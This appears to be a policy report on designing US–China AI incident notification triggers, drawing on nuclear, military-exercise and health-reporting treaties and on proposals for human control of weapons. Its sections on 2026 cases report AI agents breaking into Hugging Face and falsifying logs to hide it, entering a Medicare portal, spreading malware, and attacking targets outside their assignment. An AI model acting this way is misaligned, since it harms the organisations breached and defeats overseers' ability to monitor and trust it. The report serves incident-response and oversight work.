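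The best evidence of approval would be the battery's own log, which could record who pressed the button and when. But the owner would have to hand it over, and that might reveal the radar's range or the crew's tactics. To protect these secrets, the owner could give the other side only a hash of each log, like the fingerprints of model weights, and share the log itself after a disputed incident. The hash would show that nobody had altered the log since the hash was made, but not that the original log was accurate.

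An accurate log would still not show that the person had thought about the decision. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew relied on that classification when they decided to fire, and both airmen died.

Limits set in advance leave more evidence because some of them specify times and places. Governments already warn pilots to avoid areas where missile tests are planned. They could also declare the zones and hours in which automatic air defences may fire, and a neighbour's radar might then detect an interception outside those limits. The owner could respond that a person had approved the shot, so the text would need a presumption like Glaser's, under which the shot counts as automatic unless the owner produces the log. Declared zones would also show an attacker where the defences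 are, so this arrangement might work in peacetime but would surely stop once a war began.

A government could show foreign observers at an exercise that its operators can stop a weapon. The observers would learn that the stop control worked that day, but not whether anyone would be there to use it during an attack.

Another approach is to regulate what a weapon may target. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a working paper described by ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Investigators can sometimes establish what a weapon hit, but rarely what its operator was thinking. The port battery could still operate under this rule. But a weapon that destroys a truck also kills the driver, and investigators would have to decide which was the target.

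Verifying any of these three rules requires access, and governments have offered little. Russia told a meeting in September that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control for themselves, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey said that nothing in the expert group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data. With so little access, all three rules are nearly impossible to verify in an individual attack, and advance limits are only slightly easier to verify than the others.

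### Whether an unverified promise is worth making

A sceptic would say that a promise nobody can check restrains only the side that keeps it. Breaking it is very tempting because automation saves time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon's new guidance cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason why American forces may need "completely autonomous systems". If each side expects the other to automate, a spoken understanding is unlikely to stop either from doing so.

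A weapons ban can sometimes hold without inspections. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban has no inspections, yet no army is known to have fielded such weapons widely since. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because armies had little need for blinding lasers and badly want faster air defences. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspections, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons.

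A rule can also work inside each government without foreign inspectors to verify it. Liao argues that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If a written rule reserves a decision for a named post, an engineer has a reason to build in the approval step and an officer has grounds to refuse to skip it. To have these effects, the order must be more specific than "humans should be involved".

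The case is strongest for nuclear weapons. Neither president would gain much from letting a machine decide to use them, and both would fear an accident, so each has his own reasons to keep the 2024 promise. For the port battery, the incentives favor letting a machine decide.

If the two governments put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, they could therefore replace "major military actions" with a short list. It might include any use of nuclear weapons, any attack on the other's early-warning satellites, and any first strike on the other's territory, ships or aircraft. These decisions are rare and have visible results. For each one, the text could require a named official to give the order, and require the government to identify that official to the other side if the attack takes place. A government could still lie about who gave the order, but it would have to accept responsibility for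 the attack instead of blaming the software.

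## How nuclear, military and health agreements decide when a state must warn others

A duty to warn is easier to check than a promise of human control, because other states can often detect the event even if no one reports it. If fallout crosses a border, the neighbour's instruments detect it, and the neighbour knows whether it was warned first. Governments have accepted such duties for more than fifty years, covering nuclear weapons, reactors, disease and military exercises. The rules for exercises are in the Vienna Document, which governments in Europe, North America and Central Asia first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011.

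| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on accidental nuclear war, 1971 | An unexplained incident with "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" that "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" | "immediately" |
| Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" | "forthwith" |
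| Vienna Document, 2011 version | An exercise with "at least 9,000 troops" | "42 days or more in advance" |
| International Health Regulations | "all events which may constitute a public health emergency of international concern" | "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information" |

The two nuclear agreements set neither a numerical threshold for warning other states nor a numerical deadline for doing so. The Vienna Document sets both, and the health regulations set only the numerical deadline.

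### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the first of these duties alongside SALT I. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) covers possible detonations, false alarms and missile tests. Each side must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, but only when this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory "in the direction of the other Party". Urgent messages go mainly through the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

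The condition about the risk of war leaves the decision to warn with the government whose own systems raised the alarm. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into American warning computers, which displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors within minutes and found no sign of one. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter within days. Under the agreement's wording, an American lawyer could have argued that the warning systems had detected only a simulation and no objects, and a Soviet lawyer could have replied, with equal support from the text, that the agreement was meant to cover just this kind of scare.

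The launch rule had a clearer gap, because it did not require the Soviet Union to announce a missile that stayed inside Soviet territory, such as one fired from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, although American satellites would see the launch. The two governments closed the gap with the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State, 1988), which requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. A launch is planned and has an unmistakable beginning, so the drafters did not need to make notice depend on how risky the launch was.

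A notice also has to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks ahead about a research rocket it launched on 25 January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

### Radiation that crosses a border

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

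The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) divides the warning into two steps. The state first tells the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what kind of accident has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It then "promptly" sends whatever it knows about the cause, the quantity released and the weather. An official can therefore give the first warning before anyone understands the accident. The convention covers any reactor "wherever located" but does not list nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside its scope.

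The convention does not define "radiological safety significance". In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to harm people there. Wind models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses used fuel at Mayak. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state gave notice of one.

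Even if the release did come from Mayak, Russia could argue that it was never significant for another state. Its neighbours could reply that the duty covers releases that "may" cross a border, and that an operator cannot know in the first hour where the wind will carry the material. A limit in becquerels, the unit of radioactivity, would have narrowed this legal dispute, but the dispute over where the release came from would have continued.

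### Counting troops

Under the Vienna Document, a government must announce an ordinary ground exercise if it involves at least 9,000 troops, and must invite foreign observers if it involves at least 13,000. Separate thresholds for tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery can also trigger either duty.

Russia and Belarus held their Zapad-2017 exercise from 14 to 20 September 2017. They declared about 12,700 troops, about 250 tanks and up to 200 artillery pieces. These figures were all below the Vienna Document's observation limits of 13,000 troops, 300 tanks and 250 artillery pieces. Western officials estimated that 70,000 to 100,000 or more troops took part. After the exercise, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the number of troops had significantly exceeded the announced figure. Russia rejected such claims. Belarus voluntarily invited some foreign observers, but they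 had fewer rights than they would have had under the Vienna Document.

Much of the disagreement was about what counted as one exercise. The Vienna Document applies its thresholds to activities under a single operational command. Other Russian forces were training elsewhere at the same time, and Moscow treated those drills as separate, while NATO governments saw them as parts of one large rehearsal. The limit of 13,000 was clear, but the two sides could not agree on how to apply it without first agreeing on which drills to count together.

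States don't have to give the 42 days' notice for exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops, because the notice would alert those troops. Russia ordered such a drill, with about 150,000 troops, on 26 February 2014, just before its forces took over Crimea.

### Four questions about an outbreak

Nobody could write a complete list of future diseases, so the International Health Regulations combine a short list with a set of questions. The amended text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza requires notification. For other events, officials answer four questions, here in the wording of PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas:

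1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

The state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the four yes-or-no questions is yes. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, 11 require notification. A dispute about one question changes the result only if exactly one of the other three answers is yes, which happens in three of their eight combinations. A government that wants to avoid notifying may therefore have to dispute more than one answer. The answer to the fourth question can be yes merely because foreign officials or international journalists have asked about the event.

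The 24 hours begin once officials have assessed the information. A national ministry has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so it could take three days to give warning and still be on time. Local clinics and regional offices must pass reports on "immediately", with no limit in hours.

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested the questions on the national offices that use them. Between November 2009 and January 2010, offices in 142 states judged whether a state should notify the WHO of each of ten invented events. For six events, at least 76 percent agreed that it should. For the other four, the offices split almost evenly, with 54 to 60 percent choosing the more common answer. A panel of seven experts judged that none of those four required notification.

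The offices typically recognised four of the five events that the experts wanted reported, but correctly ruled out only two of the four that the experts did not. Their errors were therefore mostly false alarms, which do less harm in a warning system than misses. It is more worrying for a treaty that 64 percent of the offices broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once.

Some of the disagreement came from words that a negotiator might easily accept, such as "unusual" and "serious". In one hypothetical outbreak, the bacteria resisted every antibiotic. Most offices called it serious, so their decision depended on whether they still considered such resistance unusual. They also disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was serious, and Haustein and colleagues concluded that only numerical thresholds would produce complete agreement on that question.

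### Wuhan and the "pandemic emergency"

On 31 December 2019, the health commission in the Chinese city of Wuhan published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The WHO's office in China found the notice online, and on 1 January the WHO asked the Chinese government to verify it. The International Health Regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January.

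China maintains that it informed the WHO in good time. The harder dispute is about late December, when doctors in Wuhan were already seeing the cases. The deadline for notifying the WHO runs from the government's own assessment, so a government can postpone it by delaying the assessment. Outsiders cannot easily tell when officials made one. The 48-hour limit on assessments is meant to prevent such delay, but it starts only when an urgent report reaches the national level.

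In 2024, governments added "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause" to the events that officials must assess using the four questions. The phrase closely describes the outbreak in Wuhan. But such clusters are not on the list of diseases that always require notification, so officials still have to judge whether to report them.

The government decides whether to notify, but the WHO's director-general decides whether the event is an international emergency. In January 2020 his advisers were divided over the new coronavirus and suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. He declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. The 2024 amendments instead added a level above the existing one, the "pandemic emergency". A communicable disease reaches it only if all of these are true:

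- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid and coordinated international action across whole governments and societies.

The director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full, because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions. But the articles on how to respond mostly apply to every international emergency, "including a pandemic emergency", so declaring one adds few duties under those articles. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them and is not bound by them, according to the South Centre (2025).

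### A scale that informs the public

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is about ten times more severe than the one below it, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *The International Nuclear Event Scale*.

A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan on 11 March 2011. On 18 March the Japanese regulator rated the damage to each of three reactors at level 5, although France's regulator had already rated the accident at level 6. On 12 April Japan replaced the three ratings with a single provisional level 7, as the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records.

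The change depended on an estimate of the radioactive material that had escaped into the air. A release counts as level 7 if it is equivalent to more than "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels of iodine-131. Other substances have to be converted first, and the figures in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), from Japan's economy ministry, imply a factor of 40 for caesium-137:

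*iodine equivalent = iodine-131 + 40 × caesium-137*

The regulator estimated releases of 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine and 6,100 of caesium, or about 370,000 in iodine equivalent. A second Japanese body estimated about 630,000. Both totals were far above the level 7 threshold, so the difference did not affect the rating. Chernobyl, also rated level 7, released about 5.2 million, so the level covers accidents whose releases differ roughly tenfold.

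By the scale's measure, going from level 5 to level 7 meant that the accident was about a hundred times more severe. Much of the increase reflected new knowledge about what had already happened, but someone who followed only the ratings could easily have thought that the plant had suddenly become far more dangerous.

The delay did little practical harm, because INES does not trigger emergency measures. States use it voluntarily, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that it is "not a notification or reporting system" for emergencies. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* adds that officials should not base emergency measures on it. Officials need to consider the weather, the number of people nearby and how quickly those people could leave, which the rating does not include.

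Japan's emergency law used triggers that the plant's operator could observe at once, such as the loss of all alternating-current power and the failure of emergency cooling. The operator reported both within about 90 minutes of the tsunami, and the government declared a nuclear emergency that evening. On 11 April, the day before it raised the accident's rating to level 7, the government announced further evacuation areas where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation over the next year. A treaty that required a warning only at level 7 would not have obliged Japan to warn other states until a month after the accident began.

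### Choosing a kind of trigger

These cases suggest different uses for numerical thresholds, sets of questions and graded scales.

| Kind of trigger | Speed | Resistance to manipulation | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Fast for planned activities; slow if experts must first estimate the number | A government can stay just below it or split an activity, but evidence can expose a false figure | Very little |
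| Several questions | Officials can answer before they have exact figures | Changing one fact may not be enough, but a government can give itself convenient answers | A great deal |
| Graded scale | Depends on the test for each grade | A government may prefer the lower grade | Moderate; minor events can carry lighter duties |

A numerical threshold suits missile launches and military exercises because the government knows the number when it makes its plans. In an accident, officials can apply a threshold quickly only if an instrument measures the number directly. The total radioactive release at Fukushima took weeks to estimate, but the loss of power was obvious within minutes. For accidents, a few questions usually work better, since officials can give provisional answers and correct them later.

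Under the health regulations, officials who lack the information to answer the questions should still keep the WHO informed and consult it. The WHO generally may not pass these early messages to other governments until, for example, it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. This makes early reporting less risky for the government that does it.

A graded scale still needs numbers or questions to assign each grade. It lets a government send a short notice about a minor event without treating it as a crisis, but only if the agreement ties a duty to each grade. If the same scale also informs the public, officials may hesitate to raise the rating for fear of causing panic, which would delay the warning to the other government as well. Using separate scales for governments and the public would avoid this.

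A list of events that always require notification works faster than any of these. Under the health regulations, for example, a state must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, apply the same idea to AI incidents. However, the list in the health regulations would not have covered the new disease in Wuhan, so it needs to be used together with the questions.

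### Calls that nobody answered

Even with a good trigger, the other government may not answer the call. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. China also left a separate military telephone link dormant, without formally suspending it, during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Setting up a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, twice as long as the health regulations allow for a notification.

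These four notable failures are not a complete record, so they do not show how often the lines work, but they do show that the lines can fail in a crisis, when they matter most. Better definitions would not have helped, because both governments knew that the bombing and the collision had happened. In 2022 China cancelled other military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, and Karson and Koh interpret the silence on the telephone link as part of the same signal of displeasure.

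They recommend that civilian agencies run any channel for AI, since military links may be especially exposed to such disputes. They also recommend that staff use the channel routinely between emergencies. The existing agreements offer two further remedies. The 1986 convention requires contact points that are "available continuously", and the health regulations require national offices that the WHO can reach at all times. Both also let a state fulfil its duty by sending information, without waiting for the other side to agree to talk.

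A US–China agreement could require a written notice to a staffed office and reserve the telephone for follow-up questions. The recipient could read the notice even while refusing to talk. The two offices could also exchange a short message every week, even when there were no incidents to report. A missing message would reveal a problem with the channel within days, before either side needed it for a warning.

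## Setting triggers and alert levels for AI incidents

A weekly test message would keep an AI channel working, but the staff at each end would still need to know which events to report. Four cases from 2026 show how hard that is to decide.

### Four test cases

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

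The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report in August. In a separate investigation, METR found that roughly 700 of the about 1,200 agents in an exercise took part in the break-in. VOA reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

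On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In the fourth case, Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

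### What developers must already report

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which also has four forms:

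- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

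The accounts of the four cases mention no deaths or injuries, so under SB 53 only the deception clause seems likely to apply. The falsified logs at Hugging Face look like deception, but if the logs belonged to Hugging Face, OpenAI could argue that the agents had deceived their victim and not their developer. The clause exempts behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's exercise tested hacking, so the exemption probably would not apply.

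The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is easier to apply here because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable if the developer suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
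| AI Act and code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act and code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

A warning between governments can be no faster than these domestic reports. If a Californian company discovers a reportable incident on 1 March, it can lawfully wait until 16 March to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is not part of the federal government. Even if Washington had promised to warn Beijing within 24 hours of learning about an incident, Beijing might not hear until 17 March or much later, without anyone breaking a rule. A binding duty between governments therefore needs a domestic deadline shorter than the international one, and a rule that sends the report straight to the office that runs the channel.

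Karson and Koh accept that weak domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they argue against waiting for it to mature, because setting up the channel will also take time. That is reasonable for a voluntary channel. But even good domestic laws would miss some events. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that intelligence services and journalists detected some state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems.

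### Eight questions for an international response

The most detailed attempt to write a trigger is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (April 2026), the full version of the stress test by Gomez and colleagues. They reviewed eight sets of incident rules from fields such as health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation, along with the European and Californian laws. They chose a small set of features that recurred across these rules, from 27 candidates, and turned them into a flowchart that sorts each incident into one of three categories. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

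1. **Was AI a cause?** Officials record how confident they are, and keep doubtful cases while they look for more evidence.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework proposes no exclusions of its own but leaves room for those in existing law, such as military systems.
3. **Does an immediate trigger apply?** There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system. Any of these means escalation, even if no harm has occurred.
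4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** Officials add up the harm from incidents that share a cause. The incidents must fall within about 30 days of each other if they share a model or other technical component, 60 days if they share a type of use, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour.
5. **Has it done severe harm?** Officials rate the harm in each of ten categories on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any category means escalation.
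6. **Is it crossing borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action in another jurisdiction. Other harm that is spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. **Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?** If so, it escalates, even if it has stopped spreading.
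8. **Was it a near miss?** An alert follows if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same weakness could affect other developers or countries.

For the seventh question, Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the fraction of the situation before the incident that nobody can recover, from 0 (everything) to 1 (nothing). They put it into a formula for the lasting damage:

*damage = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ*

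*C* is the cost for each affected organisation, *N* is the number of organisations, and *Cᵣ* is the cost of adjusting to the new situation. Suppose an AI system corrupts records worth $50,000 at each of 200 clinics. If backups restore 90 percent of them, *D* is 0.1 and the lasting loss is $1 million plus *Cᵣ*. On the first day nobody knows whether the backups work, so officials should assume the worst value of *D* that fits the evidence. Here that is 1, which makes the estimate $10 million. They can lower it later. This caution makes sense for a rare disaster, but *D* is uncertain at the start of most incidents, so assuming the worst will also cause many false alarms.

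Gomez and colleagues then tried the flowchart on ten incidents. The flowchart escalated five, including an espionage campaign in which state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts. In one of these, researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database for AI agents. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, but they reported the flaw before anyone did serious damage. The flowchart discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody knew whether AI had played a part. The test is useful for finding ambiguities but provides little evidence of accuracy, because the same researchers wrote the questions, chose the incidents and judged the answers.

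Some of the ambiguities are in the framework itself. The flowchart escalates any severe harm, while the shorter version of the paper also requires the harm to be spreading across borders. The two versions also give different reasons for escalating a wave of sexualized deepfakes. In the shorter version, the combined harm was severe enough. In the full version, no category reached level 4, and the deepfakes were escalated because they had spread across borders.

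The sixth question, whether harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions, has a gap that matters more for a treaty between two states. In the hospital example, the company was in State A but all the harm was in State B, so the answer is no. If the agents had briefly disturbed one website in each state, the answer would be yes and the incident would escalate, however small the harm. In a bilateral agreement, the question should be whether a system operated from one party's territory has affected the other's.

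A rule about patterns works only if officials reopen old cases when new ones come to light. In 2026, the Medicare entry came 23 days before the Hugging Face attack began. If the two shared a model or testing software, they would count as one pattern under the fourth question. But in July the Australian government had not yet heard of the Medicare entry, so nobody there could have connected them.

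### Narrower triggers

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring each developer to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in that document. For example, if a developer claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack the power grid, and then found an amateur using it to do so, it would have 24 hours to tell a government agency.

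The advantage is that the developer does much of the classifying in advance, and near misses count. But Ortega acknowledges that a developer could reduce its duties by claiming less, so a government agency might have to review the claims. He also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The approach is also harder to use between rivals, because Beijing could not judge whether an event had weakened an American company's claims without reading a document about the weak points of the company's model.

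Karson and Koh define an AI incident as "a discrete event" in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes gradual problems. It also excludes most small break-ins, because they do not need a large-scale response.

Other specialists have suggested triggers. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gave the example of agents getting into sensitive infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US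 and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that Bessent described the American proposal as covering incidents that could threaten national security.

In the hospital example, where an unreleased model's agents stopped the billing system for 40 minutes, these differences would determine whether State A has to call.

| Proposal | Trigger | Does State A have to warn State B? |
|---|---|---|
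| Triolo | Unauthorized access by an agent | Yes |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |
| LaRoche | Access to sensitive infrastructure | Only if a billing system is "sensitive" |
| Bessent | A possible threat to national security | State A decides |
| Karson and Koh | Danger that needs a large-scale response | Probably not |
| Ortega | A weakened claim about a released model | No, because the model is unreleased |
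| Gomez and colleagues | Eight questions | An alert, if the agents could have done severe harm; otherwise no |

Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply because it depends on one event that leaves traces in the victim's logs. It would also produce the most reports, and it doesn't cover the theft of a model or a model's help with a pathogen. It works best as the lowest level on a scale of alerts.

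### Harm done, or only narrowly avoided

An alert issued only after harm occurs will often come too late. A developer can detect that someone has copied a model's weights, but it may never learn what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would allow a warning before harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. The theft of a model with advanced hacking skills meets all three conditions.

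It is hard to decide how close to an accident an event must come to count as a near miss. American nuclear plants solve this with a list of technical failures to report. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. An AI agreement could list similar failures, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should have been isolated. An engineer can confirm such a failure without estimating what might have happened next.

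Slow harms need a different method. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This condition is continuing, so a duty to report it as an incident would apply every day. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting an accepted baseline and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. This is sensible for domestic regulators, but an emergency channel should probably leave such harms out, as Karson and Koh recommend.

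### Accident or attack

Karson and Koh want the channel to cover dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions and misuse by criminals, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. This distinction is sound in principle, but it can't be part of the trigger, because a government whose network has been breached needs the call in the first hours, before it knows whether the breach was an accident. LaRoche notes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

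Health and finance rules avoid this problem by requiring reports of what happened before anyone determines who was responsible. An AI trigger can work the same way. For example, State A would report that a system operated from its territory had entered State B's networks, and explain the incident later.

State A could abuse this rule by launching a deliberate attack and reporting it as an accident. Its notice should therefore include facts that State B can check against its own logs, such as which computers the AI system reached and when. State B has good reason to doubt the explanation if the intrusion continues after State A says it has stopped. An end to the intrusion is only weak evidence of an accident, though, because State A would also end a spying operation once it had finished.

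AI incidents are most dangerous when a system interferes with nuclear command networks. Leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. A civilian office could still handle the other cases, as long as its staff know which few events they must pass on at once.

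A trigger for model theft also needs careful wording. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models for use in their own, and China called the charge groundless. If the agreement made "theft of a model" a trigger, the United States might call each campaign an incident. Limiting the trigger to the unauthorized copying of weights would keep that dispute out of the channel.

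### Who decides, and when the clock starts

The developer usually learns the facts first and has the strongest reason to call an incident minor. Its internal threshold for reporting may also be too high. OpenAI once closed a ChatGPT account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because it did not think the case met its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

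A developer should therefore report facts, and a government office should assign the level. Two governments have no equivalent of the WHO's director-general to settle the level between them. One workable rule would let each government assign a provisional level, with the higher one applying until they agree. The affected government could then raise the level if the reporting government plays an incident down. The affected government might also exaggerate to get more information, so even the highest level should require sharing only a limited set of facts.

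The choice of starting point can matter more than the number of hours. Take the Medicare case, and suppose that OpenAI had noticed the entry on 1 September and classified it as reportable on 9 September. Those two dates are invented. With a 72-hour limit, the warning on 10 September would have been 81 days late, six days late or on time:

| The clock starts at | Date | 72 hours end on | Warning on 10 September |
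|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 18 June | 21 June | 81 days late |
| Discovery | 1 September | 4 September | 6 days late |
| Classification | 9 September | 12 September | On time |

Starting the reporting deadline at the event would punish developers for not reporting intrusions they could not have known about. OpenAI could not have announced its role in the Hugging Face attack by 14 July, for example, because it did not identify that role until 20 July. If the deadline instead starts when the company classifies the incident, the company can delay reporting by putting off the classification, much as governments can delay a health notification by postponing their own assessment.

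Discovery is the best of the three, but the text must specify who has to discover what. A strict version would start the clock when any employee or contractor of the developer has good reason to think that its system entered someone else's computer. Under that rule, the Hugging Face clock might have started before 20 July if an OpenAI engineer read the public disclosure on 16 July and suspected the company's own test. OpenAI would probably argue that suspicion is not discovery. The "reasonable likelihood" standard in the EU's code leaves less room for that argument but does not rule it out.

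The notice should also give the date of the event. A gap of several weeks between the event and its discovery would not violate the deadline, but it would show the other government that the developer's monitoring was poor.

### What the message says and what the receiver does

An early message has to be short. Ortega's form has space for the events that led to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done about it. EU cybersecurity rules spread the work over three reports: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI agreement could use the same stages. The first notice might contain only:

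- when the incident began and when the developer discovered it;
- which of the receiver's computers the system reached, as far as the sender knows;
- whether the system is still active, and whether the developer has confirmed that it can stop it;
- what signs of the intrusion the receiver should look for;
- the name of a technical contact who is on duty.

This list leaves out the model's weights, its test scores and the developer's name. It also leaves out blame, because Karson and Koh want the channel to carry technical facts, not accusations or intelligence. The fourth item is the most sensitive because signs that help a defender find an intrusion may also reveal how the model works.

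The receiver needs duties as well, or the sender will have little reason to be frank. It could promise to confirm receipt within two hours, to use the information only to protect its networks, and to say whether it sees the same activity. A promise not to retaliate would be harder to obtain, but the receiver could instead commit to asking for an explanation through the channel before publicly blaming the other government. Even that promise would be hard to keep if hospitals were failing and ministers wanted to respond.

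Both offices need people who can understand the message. Karson and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, and China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. They suggest this partly so that warnings can reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy.

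### An illustrative scale

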